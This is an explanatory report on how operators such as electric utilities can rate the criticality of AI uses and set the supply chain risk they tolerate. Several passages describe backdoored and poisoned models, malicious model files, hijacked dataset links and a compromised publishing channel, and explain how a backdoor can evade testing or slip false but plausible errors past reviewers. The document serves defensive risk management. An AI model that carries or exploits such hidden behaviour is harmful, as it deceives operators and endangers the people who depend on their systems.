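# Accepting residual supply chain risk in AI: matching the risk tolerated to the criticality of the use

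## What residual supply chain risk is and the choice it leaves an operator

An AI supply chain is everything an AI system depends on that others make or run: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The operator, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the result, can vet its suppliers, test what they deliver and limit what the system may do, but it cannot rule out that somebody tampered with a component. The risk that remains after these precautions is residual risk, and every operator bears some of it, whether or not anyone there has decided to accept it.

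Suppose an electric utility downloads a pre-trained language model, meaning one that another developer has already trained on a large body of text. Office staff use it to summarise meetings, and the control room would like to use it to read incoming alarms and recommend which circuits to switch. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, says that language models in infrastructure typically do office work, but it also discusses AI that gives recommendations to the people running a plant. If somebody planted a backdoor in the utility's model (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), it would affect both uses, because both would run the same file. If nobody at the utility can find out who assembled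 the model's training data, the utility has to decide whether to treat that doubt the same way in both jobs.

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, argue that it should not. A dataset whose creators nobody can identify may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model ordinary language, in their view, and still be unsuitable for critical tasks. This is a reasoned judgement and they ran no experiment to support it, but it follows from the usual definition of risk. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework for managing AI risk that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest version multiplies them:

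exposure = likelihood × impact

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance the model carries a working backdoor is 1 in 1,000. If a corrupted summary costs $10,000 to fix, the expected loss is $10. If a corrupted switching recommendation costs $50 million in damage and lost supply, the expected loss is $50,000. The likelihood of an attack may also differ between the two uses, since an attacker has more reason to trigger the backdoor in a control room than in a meeting.

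### The six components

The list of six components comes from guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published on 16 October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with counterpart agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) distributes a copy of the full text as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

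| Component | What it is | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | An attacker alters some examples so that the model misreads a certain kind of input (poisoning) |
| Model | The trained file that turns inputs into outputs | An attacker packs malicious code into the file, and the code runs when someone loads it |
| Software | The libraries and tools around the model | Users install a tampered library and get cryptocurrency-mining malware with it, as happened in 2024 |
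| Infrastructure | Servers, networks and cloud platforms | A new protocol for traffic between machines complicates the firewall rules, and an intruder finds the gap |
| Hardware | Processors, including specialised AI chips | An attacker alters the firmware, the code built into a device, and gains access to the data on it |
| Third-party services | Anything from data hosting to a fully managed AI system | Attackers break into the provider and reach its customers from there |

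Much of this is familiar from ordinary computing. The eight agencies concentrate on what AI adds and refer readers elsewhere for general supply chain security. AI differs most in its data and models. A model's behaviour is determined by a very large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. The data may also change, because some of the largest training sets are lists of web links with no stored copies behind them. Sheh and Geappen, drawing on earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, describe how an attacker can register a lapsed web domain on such a list and control what the next person to download the dataset receives from that domain.

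The agencies also count low-quality and biased data as risks, although these do harm without any attacker. Compromise is a narrower term that covers only deliberate tampering.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and the four responses

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguard (security texts say "control") is in place. For the control-room assistant, it would be the risk of taking the model straight from a public repository and letting it switch circuits by itself. Suppose the utility first tests the model on an isolated machine and removes its ability to send commands, so its recommendations take effect only if a person acts on them. The remaining, or residual, risk is that a backdoor goes undetected in testing and a staff member follows the bad advice it causes.

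Few organisations observe inherent risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) mostly uses "current risk" instead, because an enterprise will usually have done something to reduce its risk already. Each assessment starts where the previous one ended, so one year's residual risk becomes the next year's current risk. NIST also suggests that an organisation may record a target residual risk, the level it wants to reach, alongside its present level. Recording both is useful because the gap between them shows how much risk the organisation still has to reduce.

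Residual risk can also fall on people who did not decide to accept it. NIST warns in its AI framework that this risk directly affects end users and communities. When a utility accepts a risk in its control room, the households on the circuit are exposed to it too, even though they were not consulted.

NIST distinguishes four ways of responding to a risk, and an operator can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it.

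An operator avoids a risk by making sure it cannot occur, usually by not doing the activity at all. The utility might decide that no language model will make safety decisions on its network. CISA and its partners recommend this, saying that such models "almost certainly should not be used" for the purpose. They do so because the models are unreliable and tend to make things up, but following the advice also removes the danger of a backdoor affecting those decisions. The utility also loses whatever benefit the system would have brought, and NIST recommends taking that loss into account.

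Reducing a risk (NIST's word is "mitigate") means lowering the likelihood of a compromise or the harm it does. The utility could load the model only in a file format that cannot run code, which lowers the likelihood of one kind of attack. It could also require a person to approve each switching action, which lowers the harm a compromised model could do.

Transfer means sharing the consequences with someone else, for instance through cyber insurance or a contract that makes a vendor liable. Insurance may pay for a damaged transformer, but it will not undo the hours customers spent without power, and NIST notes that the organisation also bears the loss of their trust. A utility can also transfer risk by paying a vendor to host and run its AI model, but this adds a third-party service to its supply chain, and the utility may never see the vendor's own suppliers.

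That leaves acceptance, a deliberate decision to bear a stated residual risk. An organisation that doesn't know about a risk, or knows and says nothing, has not accepted it in this sense. For the meeting summaries, the utility might record that it cannot trace the training data, that a corrupted summary would do little harm, and that it will use the model anyway. NIST reserves acceptance for risks within the organisation's tolerance and requires the organisation to keep monitoring them. An organisation can also accept a risk and set money aside, for example to hire outside specialists if the harm occurs.

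Most real decisions combine these. An operator reduces a risk as far as seems worthwhile and then accepts what is left, so using an imperfect safeguard nearly always means accepting some risk. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) set out the order of these decisions. The practitioner first compares the exposure with the organisation's tolerance and may accept the risk if it is within that tolerance. If it is not, the practitioner looks for safeguards or a transfer that would bring it within tolerance. If nothing works at a sensible cost, the organisation must avoid the risk, though Quinn and colleagues expect this to be rare.

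They also say that, before that point, the people who run the system can go back to their managers and renegotiate the tolerance. Sometimes that is right, because a limit can be badly set. But it also allows an organisation to approve almost anything by moving the limit to match the risk, which is a good reason to set the limit before anyone becomes attached to a particular product.

### Appetite and tolerance

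NIST distinguishes "risk appetite" from "risk tolerance", though people often use them as synonyms. Risk appetite is the most senior leaders' broad statement of the kinds and amount of risk they will take in pursuit of the organisation's aims. Risk tolerance is the specific application of that statement, narrow enough for someone to check.

Quinn and colleagues give hypothetical examples that pair a risk appetite with a tolerance. The board of a healthcare provider declares a low appetite for weaknesses in how people log in to its systems. It requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for every critical healthcare application, but some other devices that do not yet support it may operate without it. A university has no appetite for losing sensitive data but expects that students will lose some laptops. It tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10%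 of the laptops, as long as nobody is allowed to store sensitive data on them.

In both pairs the limit depends on what is at stake, even though the hazard, a weak login or a missing laptop, is the same. The utility could write a similar pair. Its board might state that it has no appetite for AI faults that interrupt supply. The tolerance under that statement might allow a model of unknown origin for office text but not for any job whose output reaches the control room.

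For an AI supply chain, risk tolerance is the most residual risk that the organisation will bear in a given use case, meaning one job in one setting. NIST's AI framework does not prescribe a level, and describes the acceptable level as highly dependent on context and specific to the use case. Law and regulation can narrow the operator's choice of level. The developer of a pre-trained model cannot make that choice for the operator, because the developer often does not know what the operator will use the model for. The operator, in turn, may not realise that its use creates risks the developer never considered.

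### Why some risk always remains

It would be simpler to insist on certainty about every component. There are at least three obstacles to that.

The standard check on a file detects only changes made after the file was signed. A publisher runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. The operator recomputes the hash from its own copy and checks it against the signature. If they match, the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. As NCSC-NZ and its partners point out, a match is no evidence about changes made before publication. If the training data was already poisoned, the publisher signs a poisoned model in good faith and the check succeeds. The check also doesn't help much when attackers take over the publishing process, as they did in October 2026 with LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to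 language models. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen access tokens to push and approve malicious packages on the official distribution channels.

Testing a component may not reveal that it was tampered with at the source. The agencies say poisoned data is hard to detect because datasets are large and complex, especially if the data was bad from the start. A model with a backdoor performs normally until it meets its trigger, so it can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger. The reference data that testers use for comparison may also be poisoned. The agencies also report that malicious model files continue to get past the security checks on popular sharing platforms. Better records of provenance (where a component came from and who has changed it) would help, but the agencies say methods for tracking every change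 to a dataset are still in development.

The remaining obstacle is that operators see little of the supply chain. A company that buys access to a model over the internet cannot inspect the training data, servers and software behind the interface. Sheh and Geappen write that most vendors of large general-purpose models allow little or no tracing up their supply chain. Their example is a hospital that commissions a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot normally relies on a specialised medical model but may fall back on a general one when the medical model is unavailable, and the hospital will not know this unless it thinks to ask. They also note that a routine update to the tablet on which staff type patient records can add an AI-assisted keyboard that nobody in the organisation chose.

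The available figure for how common this poor visibility is comes from *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal, a British innovation company, and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Eighteen people from 13 organisations completed their multiple-choice survey ahead of a workshop in September 2025. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* reports that 78% had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, which fits 14 of the 18. It also reports that 28% of the organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems, which would be about five respondents.

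This is very thin evidence. Even with a random sample of 18, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 91%, and this sample was not random. The respondents were connected to a workshop on the subject, some worked for the same organisation, and the named participants lean towards technology, security and defence, including Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems. No electric utility, water company or hospital is named. The survey therefore can't show whether a small water company sees even less of its supply chain than Microsoft does, though one might guess so. It does show that some organisations with plenty of technical skill have poor visibility of their supply chains.

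NIST says that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes staff and money away from more serious risks. For example, a utility that spent a year tracing the training data of its meeting summariser would have less time to address risks in its control room.

### What the agencies leave to the operator

The joint guidance applies to nearly any organisation that builds or deploys AI, from those that develop their own systems to those that supply only training data and outsource the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March changes, lists new sections on assessing supply chain integrity, updating risk management for AI, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing model performance, which give operators more safeguards to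 choose from than they had in 2025.

The guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners has no rule for choosing among the measures it lists. The agencies say organisations should decide which measures to prioritise, and how to apply them, from their own risk assessments. They do hint that the choice should vary with the situation. One of their safeguards is to train several models on different data and compare the results, so that a compromised model stands out, and they concede that this may be impractical "for lower-risk situations". But they do not define a lower-risk situation or say how much risk an operator may leave in place in one.

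They also write that effective risk management requires full visibility of AI systems and their supply chain, and recommend that operators obtain an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers in a system. As an aim that is sound. As a precondition it would stop most operators before they began, if the Oxford and Plexal respondents are anything to go by. A usable method has to produce a defensible decision from partial knowledge, and to ask for more knowledge where more harm could follow from being wrong. The steps are these:

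1. Rate the criticality of the use case: how much harm follows if the AI system fails or an attacker subverts it.
2. Fix the residual risk that the organisation will tolerate at that level of criticality.
3. Judge how likely a compromise of each component is.
4. Work out what each available safeguard would remove, and what it would cost.
5. Decide what to reduce and what to accept, or whether to drop the use case.
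6. Establish who may accept the remaining risk, and whether any law or rule forbids it.
7. Record the acceptance, review it, and withdraw it when the facts change.

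## How to rate the criticality of an AI use case

To rate criticality, an operator assumes that the AI system has already gone wrong and estimates how much harm would follow. The operator estimates how likely the system is to go wrong later, in the third step. A team that trusts a product may confuse the two and rate the harm as low when it means that the likelihood is low. It would then count the low likelihood again in the third step.

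### Five questions about the use

The operator first identifies what the AI's output can change. A meeting summary changes what people remember of a meeting, while a switching recommendation can change which streets have power. Indirect effects also count. A demand forecast does not control any equipment, but the utility buys electricity based on it.

The criticality of a use case depends partly on whether the system acts or only advises. When a system acts, each error takes effect at once, whereas bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. That offers limited protection, since a doctor in a hurry may follow a chatbot's wrong dose without checking it.

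The criticality of a use case also depends on how long a person has to catch an error. An engineer can spend several days comparing a maintenance plan with the equipment's records, but nobody can review a decision that a system carries out in milliseconds. Extra time is of little use, though, if the reviewer has no other information to compare the output with.

An independent fallback limits the harm when review fails. It is independent only if it keeps working after the fault that disables the AI system, so a backup running the same model doesn't count. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (transmission and distribution) that high-consequence actions such as autonomous grid protection may need a fallback and manual operation, whereas customer energy reports can be more automated.

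The last thing to establish is how many people and other systems depend on the output. If a forecast feeds purchasing, maintenance and dispatch, its errors affect all three.

An operator cannot answer any of this by examining the model, because the answers describe the job. The utility's language model gets two quite different sets:

| Question | Meeting summaries | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|
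| What can the output change? | Office records | Which circuits staff switch, and so who has power |
| Does it act or advise? | It advises | It advises |
| How long is there to catch an error? | Days | Minutes in a storm, sometimes less |
| Is there an independent fallback? | The notes and memories of those who attended | The ordinary alarm display and written switching procedures, if staff keep in practice |
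| Who depends on it? | A few colleagues | Every customer on the circuits, and crews working on the lines |

In both uses the AI only gives advice, but one of them can kill a line worker if staff follow a bad recommendation and energise a line that a crew is repairing.

### A catalogue for electric utilities

A utility can start from the ratings in *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which cover 25 jobs that AI might do for an electric utility. The workbook comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, and builds on the earlier report by Stewart and colleagues. It uses four levels of consequence, based on what happens if the AI system fails, gives inaccurate outputs or performs worse over time, and includes a written reason for each rating.

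| Level | Use | Harm if it goes wrong | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Asset health monitoring, which looks for signs of wear in transformers and circuit breakers | Missed wear, or needless inspections | Engineers review the results before acting, and ordinary inspections continue |
| Moderate | Forecasting of load (demand for electricity), generation and weather | The utility schedules the wrong plants or reserves and pays for corrections | Staff have hours or a day to adjust the forecast, which controls no equipment |
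| High | Dispatch of distributed energy resources, such as solar panels, batteries and car chargers | Unstable voltage, overloaded lines and damaged equipment | One system coordinates thousands of devices, and its errors can spread across several lines |
| Highest | Autonomous grid control, which changes protection settings and reroutes power by itself | Cascading failures, widespread outages and possible injuries | The system acts before anyone can check its decision |

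The reasons for the ratings are more useful than the ratings themselves. An AI system that optimises switching sequences (the order in which staff open and close circuits) for planned maintenance is rated low, because people have plenty of time to review the plan. A system that calculates them during an outage is rated high, because an error could damage equipment or endanger staff. Both systems produce the same kind of output, but staff have much less time to review it during an outage. Where a system is used can also matter. Jones and colleagues rate AI that locates faults as high, partly because in wildfire country a wrong location may delay the decision to cut power to a damaged line.

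The highest level includes an entry for "fully autonomous control systems", but its description begins with language models that recommend actions to control-room staff during complex events. The entry is rated highest because such systems operate without human approval, which doesn't fit a model that only recommends actions. A utility that copied the label would rate its control-room assistant highest, although the reasons behind the ratings would put it at high, with the outage system.

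Jones and colleagues rightly rate the maturity of the technology separately from criticality. Dispatch of distributed resources, for example, is already in wide commercial use, but errors in it can still have serious consequences.

The lower ratings hold only under certain conditions. Asset health monitoring is rated low because inspections continue regardless of what the AI system reports. But a utility may well buy the system in order to inspect less often. Once it cancels the inspections, a missed fault could go unnoticed until the transformer fails, and the reason for the low rating no longer applies. An operator should write the conditions next to the rating, so that whoever changes the use later knows to rate it again.

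The catalogue ratings can also lead the utility to count the same safeguard twice. The web version of the workbook, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, describes the catalogue level as the inherent risk of the application. An inherent rating should exclude safeguards, yet many of the lower ratings already depend on review by an engineer. Double counting occurs if the utility takes one of these low ratings and later reduces it again for the engineer's review. The utility can avoid this by first rating the use without review, then recording how far the review lowers the rating.

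### Adding up the harm

The catalogue gives a typical rating for a typical utility. For its own case, a team fills in the workbook's scoring sheet, which has nine categories: loss of service, length of outage, safety, integrity of the operating equipment, privacy, loss of critical data, economic cost, reliability metrics and reputation. Each gets a mark from 0 to 5. A 0 means no impact, 1 minimal, 3 moderate and 5 high, with 2 and 4 for cases in between. The team adds the marks:

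score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉

A total of 0 to 15 means the use is low risk, 16 to 30 medium risk, and 31 to 45 high risk.

The sheet has real merits. It makes a team consider privacy and data loss when everyone in the room is thinking about outages, and it leaves space to write down the reasons for each mark. The trouble is in the addition, as a few invented sets of marks make plain:

| Marks in the nine categories | Sum | Band | Highest mark |
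|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 5, six at 0 | 15 | Low | 5 |
| Nine at 2 | 18 | Medium | 2 |
| Six at 5, three at 0 | 30 | Medium | 5 |
| Seven at 5, two at 0 | 35 | High | 5 |

On the sheet, a score of 5 means "serious operational, financial, safety, or regulatory implications". A use with serious implications in three categories can therefore still be rated low risk, while one that does slight harm in all nine is rated medium. A use must score in at least seven categories to reach the high band.

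Plausible scores can add up to a low rating for a dangerous use. Suppose a team is scoring a robot that repairs live power lines, a job the catalogue rates high because of the danger to people nearby. The team gives it 5 for safety, since an error could kill a technician, 3 each for equipment damage and reputation, 2 for cost, and 1 each for loss of service and length of outage. The total is 15, which rates the robot as low risk.

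The categories also overlap. Reliability metrics are averages based on how many customers lose power and for how long, so one large outage raises three marks (lost service, outage length and reliability), while a death raises only the safety mark.

The scoring sheet has no override rule, such as one that makes any use with a 5 for safety high risk. It has a line at the top for the catalogue level, so an attentive team would notice that the robot is high by catalogue level and low by score, but the workbook doesn't explain how to resolve the conflict. It also doesn't match the four catalogue levels to the three score bands, which leaves high and highest sharing one band. The range of possible totals is uncertain too. The workbook's main text gives it once as 0–45 and once as 9–45, and Idaho National Laboratory's web tool gives 1–45. If the lowest possible mark were 1, three 5s and six 1s would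 total 21, which is medium.

The band can affect whether a team examines supply chain risk, because Jones and colleagues require their deeper analysis only for medium and high scores, and that analysis contains the checklist on model backdoors, third-party models and compromised software libraries. A team with a total of 15 may stop before it reaches those questions. The workbook lists a medium- or high-consequence use without a risk assessment as a warning sign, but a team that has just filled in the scoring sheet could reasonably think it has done one. The web tool is more reassuring because the report that every team receives after the first phase includes an analysis of security threats.

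In fairness, the workbook is meant to help utilities judge whether they are ready for AI, and they use the score to decide how much analysis to do next, not whether to deploy. A simple fix would be to require the full analysis whenever any category scores 5 or the catalogue level is high or highest, whatever the total.

### Taking the highest mark

US federal agencies have had a rule of this kind for two decades. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, covers three kinds of security failure: loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they shouldn't), loss of integrity (someone alters or destroys it), and loss of availability (someone prevents others from using it). The agency rates each loss as low if its effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Harm that involves loss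 of life or life-threatening injury is always rated high.

Where a system holds several types of information, the agency takes the highest value for each kind of loss. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, it then takes the highest of the three as the level of the whole system:

level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

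FIPS 199 includes a worked example of a power plant whose SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition, which staff use to monitor and operate equipment) controls the electricity supply to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and routine administrative records. The records are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Losing the integrity or availability of the sensor data would have a high impact, so the whole system is rated high, regardless of how many low-rated records it also holds. The plant's managers also raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate, because an intruder could learn how the system works.

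NIST explains in a footnote that it uses the highest mark because the three kinds of loss depend on one another, and a compromise of one usually affects the others. This is a good reason when the concern is tampering, since someone who can alter a model can often also read what passes through it or stop it from running.

If the utility applied the same rule to the scoring sheet, the live-line robot would have a level of 5 and go to the top. But under this rule, harm in many categories counts no more than harm in one, so nine marks of 3 give the same level as a single 3. Many uses also share the top level, with nothing to show which deserves attention first. A utility could take the level from the highest mark and use the sum only to rank uses within a level.

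FIPS 199 rates a system by the information it holds. For simplicity, NIST assumed that this gives an adequate worst case, so the programs don't need a separate rating. That assumption is weaker for AI, because a model that reads only public weather data might still recommend cutting power to a town. The operator can treat the recommendations as a type of information and rate the impact of losing their integrity. NIST lists only the 2004 edition of the standard, so any such adjustment is up to the organisation. The standard is optional for companies that run critical infrastructure.

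### Components that several uses share

So far the rating has applied to a use or a system. But an operator deciding how carefully to check a model file needs to know how critical the file itself is, and the file may serve several uses. The NIST report *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) describes how to work this out by going through the organisation twice.

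In the first pass, the organisation works down from its goals to the activities they depend on, then to the systems those activities need, and then to the components inside those systems. In the second pass, it starts from a component, supposes that the component has malfunctioned or been compromised, and traces the effects back up. The second pass finds connections that the first tends to miss, such as one component used in several critical systems, or several components from a single supplier.

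At each level, analysts describe what would happen under five conditions: the activity or component does not work at all, works badly, works normally, works faster or produces more than usual, or shows "unintended operations", meaning that it does its job and also something extra. A model with a backdoor fits the last condition fairly well. A team that thinks only about outages would miss it, since the model never stops working.

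Paulsen and colleagues say that a component should generally be rated no higher than the most critical system it supports. They also suggest recording the component's rating for each project. In one notation they offer, 1.3.2 would mean a component rated 2, in a system rated 3, in a project rated 1. The utility can therefore record that its language model has low criticality for meeting summaries and high criticality for the control room. The model file itself takes the higher rating, because both uses run on the same file and tampering with it would affect both.

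That ceiling can be too low. Suppose the utility runs forty office tools on one model, and each has low criticality because staff could manage without it for a week. If someone tampers with an update, all forty may fail on the same day, and the utility may be unable to send bills or answer customers. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many systems because they share a component. The second pass should reveal the shared model, and the word "generally" allows for an exception. It is safest to rate the loss of all forty tools as a separate use case.

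In the final review, Paulsen and colleagues let existing safeguards and the likelihood of trouble influence the criticality level, so an operator that judges those separately should leave them out of the rating. The method takes a good deal of work because it has five processes and needs people who know the programmes, systems and components. Paulsen and colleagues call the process idealised, and organisations may adapt it. A small water company could reasonably just list which of its systems use the same model or supplier. The method should give only a few components a high rating. If many are rated high, according to the report, some are probably outside the programme's control or not really of the highest criticality.

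### A single threshold for government

The US government takes a simpler approach to AI in its own agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on how agencies should manage AI, which took effect on 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025). According to ML Strategies (2025), the memorandum replaced the previous administration's several risk levels with one category, "high-impact AI", so a use is either high-impact or not.

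*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the definition. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- the privacy, civil liberties or civil rights of a person or organisation
- their access to housing, schooling, work, credit, insurance or other programmes
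- their access to critical government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic resources or assets, such as valuable property

IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* lists safety functions for critical infrastructure among its examples of high-impact AI uses. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that, for a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, document an impact assessment, monitor performance and give people a meaningful chance to intervene. The agency may waive some of these requirements but must publicly disclose any waiver.

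The definition covers harms that the utility workbook handles poorly. If an AI system wrongly screens out a job applicant or refuses someone a loan, the workbook's nine categories have no obvious place for the injury to that person, except perhaps as damage to the organisation's reputation. A bank or a public body would do better to start from the federal list. But a single threshold cannot distinguish a wrongly refused benefit from a wrong command at a power station.

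The rating also depends heavily on how the words "principal basis" are interpreted. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing closer risk management. Whether that is sensible depends on how recruiters use the output. The AI system has limited influence if they read every application and use it as a second opinion, but if they read only the twenty applications it ranks highest, it in effect rejects all the others.

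The same argument could exempt the utility's control-room assistant from the test, because a person approves every switching action. The utility could check how well staff catch errors by inserting wrong recommendations into a training exercise and counting how many they reject. If they approve nearly all of them, the utility should rate the assistant as though it acted without approval.

### When the fault is deliberate

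The workbook's consequence levels describe what happens when an AI system fails or becomes inaccurate. The cause doesn't matter for most purposes, but it does for supply chain risk, because an attacker can choose how the system fails. Criticality covers both accidents and attacks, and the two can deserve different ratings.

An attacker can choose the moment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad load forecast costs the utility $20,000 in most hours of the year, but $30 million in the ten hours when the grid is closest to its limits. An error that is equally likely to fall in any of the year's 8,760 hours has an average cost of

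(8,750 × $20,000 + 10 × $30,000,000) / 8,760 ≈ $54,000

An attacker who can pick the hour causes $30 million of damage, about 550 times as much. Picking the hour may not be difficult, because a forecasting model takes temperatures as an input and a heatwave could therefore trigger a backdoor. The true gap is probably smaller, since accidental errors also cluster in bad conditions. Jones and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy in load forecasts during extreme weather is one problem a utility might bring to AI. Still, a moderate rating based on the average hour would be too low for an attack.

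Attackers can also hide the errors they cause from the reviewer. Most of the low and moderate ratings in the catalogue rely on a person checking the output. That person will probably notice an absurd value, but is much less likely to notice a false one that an attacker has kept within the normal range. Errors of omission are even harder to catch. If a tampered asset health model reports a failing transformer as sound, the engineer who reviews alerts never receives one about it.

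Jones and colleagues rate AI that monitors a utility's networks for intruders as moderately critical, because it controls no equipment, other layers of defence exist and staff have time to check its alerts. This reasoning is reasonable for a detector that makes accidental errors. But a detector with a backdoor could ignore a particular intruder, and the harm would then depend on what the intruder did before another layer of defence detected them.

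Subversion also differs from accidental error in that an attacker can coordinate failures. The catalogue rates AI that adjusts customers' appliances at peak demand as moderate, partly because the effect on each customer is limited. Accidental errors may well stay small and scattered, but an attacker could switch every appliance at once. If the system controlled 500,000 water heaters of 4 kilowatts each, turning them all on together could add up to 2 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the rating accounts for subversion, this use should be rated at least high, like the dispatch of distributed resources.

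Some attacks don't involve the model's output. If a model file contains malicious code, the harm depends on what the computer that loads it can reach. A meeting summariser's output may be harmless, but if the summariser runs on a machine with access to customer records or the control network, it may give an attacker a way in. The rating therefore needs to cover what the machine can reach as well as what the output can change.

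An attacker who has subverted a model is still limited by the connections it has, so the threat of a determined attacker doesn't justify rating every use as critical, which would make the rating useless. If the summariser runs on an isolated computer, tampering with it will produce some bad summaries and little else. Limiting a system's authority can therefore lower its criticality. The number of people with the skill and motive to attack affects the likelihood of an attack, not the criticality of the use.

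It makes sense, then, to give each use two ratings, one for failure and one for subversion, and to base supply chain decisions on the higher. The utility's meeting summariser rates low for failure. For subversion, it rates low on an isolated machine, moderate on an office computer that holds customer records, and higher still if that computer can reach the control network. The control-room assistant rates high for both, because a wrong recommendation could kill a line worker, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. It stays below the highest level only while it cannot send commands and staff check its recommendations before approving them.

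## How to set the level of risk tolerated at each level of criticality

Once the utility knows how much harm a compromised AI system could do, it has to decide the highest likelihood of that harm it will accept before refusing the use. It should set this limit before it assesses any product.

Suppose a compromise of the control-room assistant would cost $60 million, and the utility has decided to bear an average loss of no more than $100,000 a year from any one AI application. Engineers estimate that a vendor's product has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, which makes the average loss $600,000. If the limit is in writing, somebody has to ask permission to accept six times as much risk and give a reason. Otherwise, the team can record $600,000 as the amount it tolerates, and nobody will notice that it chose the limit to fit the product.

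The joint principles on AI in operational technology (systems that run physical processes), published by CISA and its partners, include a fictional example of an organisation that wants AI to predict generator failures. Before recommending the technology, the organisation rightly lists what any system must achieve, including a 25% cut in downtime and a cap of 80% on the network bandwidth used to gather data. The requirement for false alarms is less exact. They only have to be "rare", a word that a team could interpret to fit almost any product.

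### What NIST leaves to the operator

NIST's AI framework doesn't set a level of risk tolerance. According to NIST, organisations should follow the existing rules and guidelines of their sector or profession, and where there are none they "should define reasonable risk tolerance". The framework doesn't explain what makes a tolerance reasonable, and NIST expects tolerances to change as AI systems, policies and social norms change.

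The framework does set one upper limit on risk. Where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. It does not quantify "catastrophic". NIST also concedes that the framework may not yet be usable in some contexts, because nobody has settled how to specify risk tolerance for them.

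The ongoing revision of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may not help organizations set risk tolerance. According to a notice in the framework, the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which bears on tolerance.

NIST plans a version of the framework, called a profile, for utilities and other critical infrastructure. In a two-page concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) say the profile will guide operators towards particular practices and help them state their requirements to suppliers. They promise "measurable steps" and attention to fail-safe operation, but they give no tolerance figures and don't say that the profile will contain any. NIST's web page for the project, *Concept Note*, was last updated in April 2026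 and has no draft, so for now operators have to work out their own limits.

### A limit based on expected loss

The simplest rule starts from the exposure formula, likelihood times impact. Let p be the yearly probability of a compromise, C its cost, and T the largest average loss per year that the organisation will bear from one application. The condition is

p × C ≤ T

and dividing by C gives the tolerated probability:

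p ≤ T / C

With T = $100,000, the tolerated annual probability of a compromise is 50% for a use where one would cost $200,000, 3.3% where it would cost $3 million, and 0.17%, or about once in 600 years, where it would cost $60 million.

The cost used to set the limit has to be that of a deliberate attack, not of an average error. In the earlier load-forecasting example, a bad forecast cost about $54,000 on average but $30 million in the hour an attacker would choose. Because the average is less than T, a utility that used it would set no limit. Using $30 million gives a limit of 0.33%.

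Choosing T is a matter for senior leaders, and they can compare it with other losses they already put up with, such as storm damage or fraud. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, wants organisations to feed technology risks into the same process as their other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces the draft, adds that they should express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technical ones. (The announcement refers to "super intelligence", the term that NIST is adopting for AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

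Because T applies to each application separately, a utility with 25 of them could lose $2.5 million in an average year without any application exceeding its limit. A team could also get a larger allowance by counting one system as ten applications. Setting a total for the whole organisation first, then dividing it among the applications, is safer.

The limit for a shared component should reflect the combined cost across all the tools that depend on it. If compromising each of forty office tools would cost $0.2 million, the rule allows each a 50% chance of compromise. But if they all run on one model, a single compromise could cost $8 million, so the limit for that model should be 1.25%.

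### Weighing disasters more heavily

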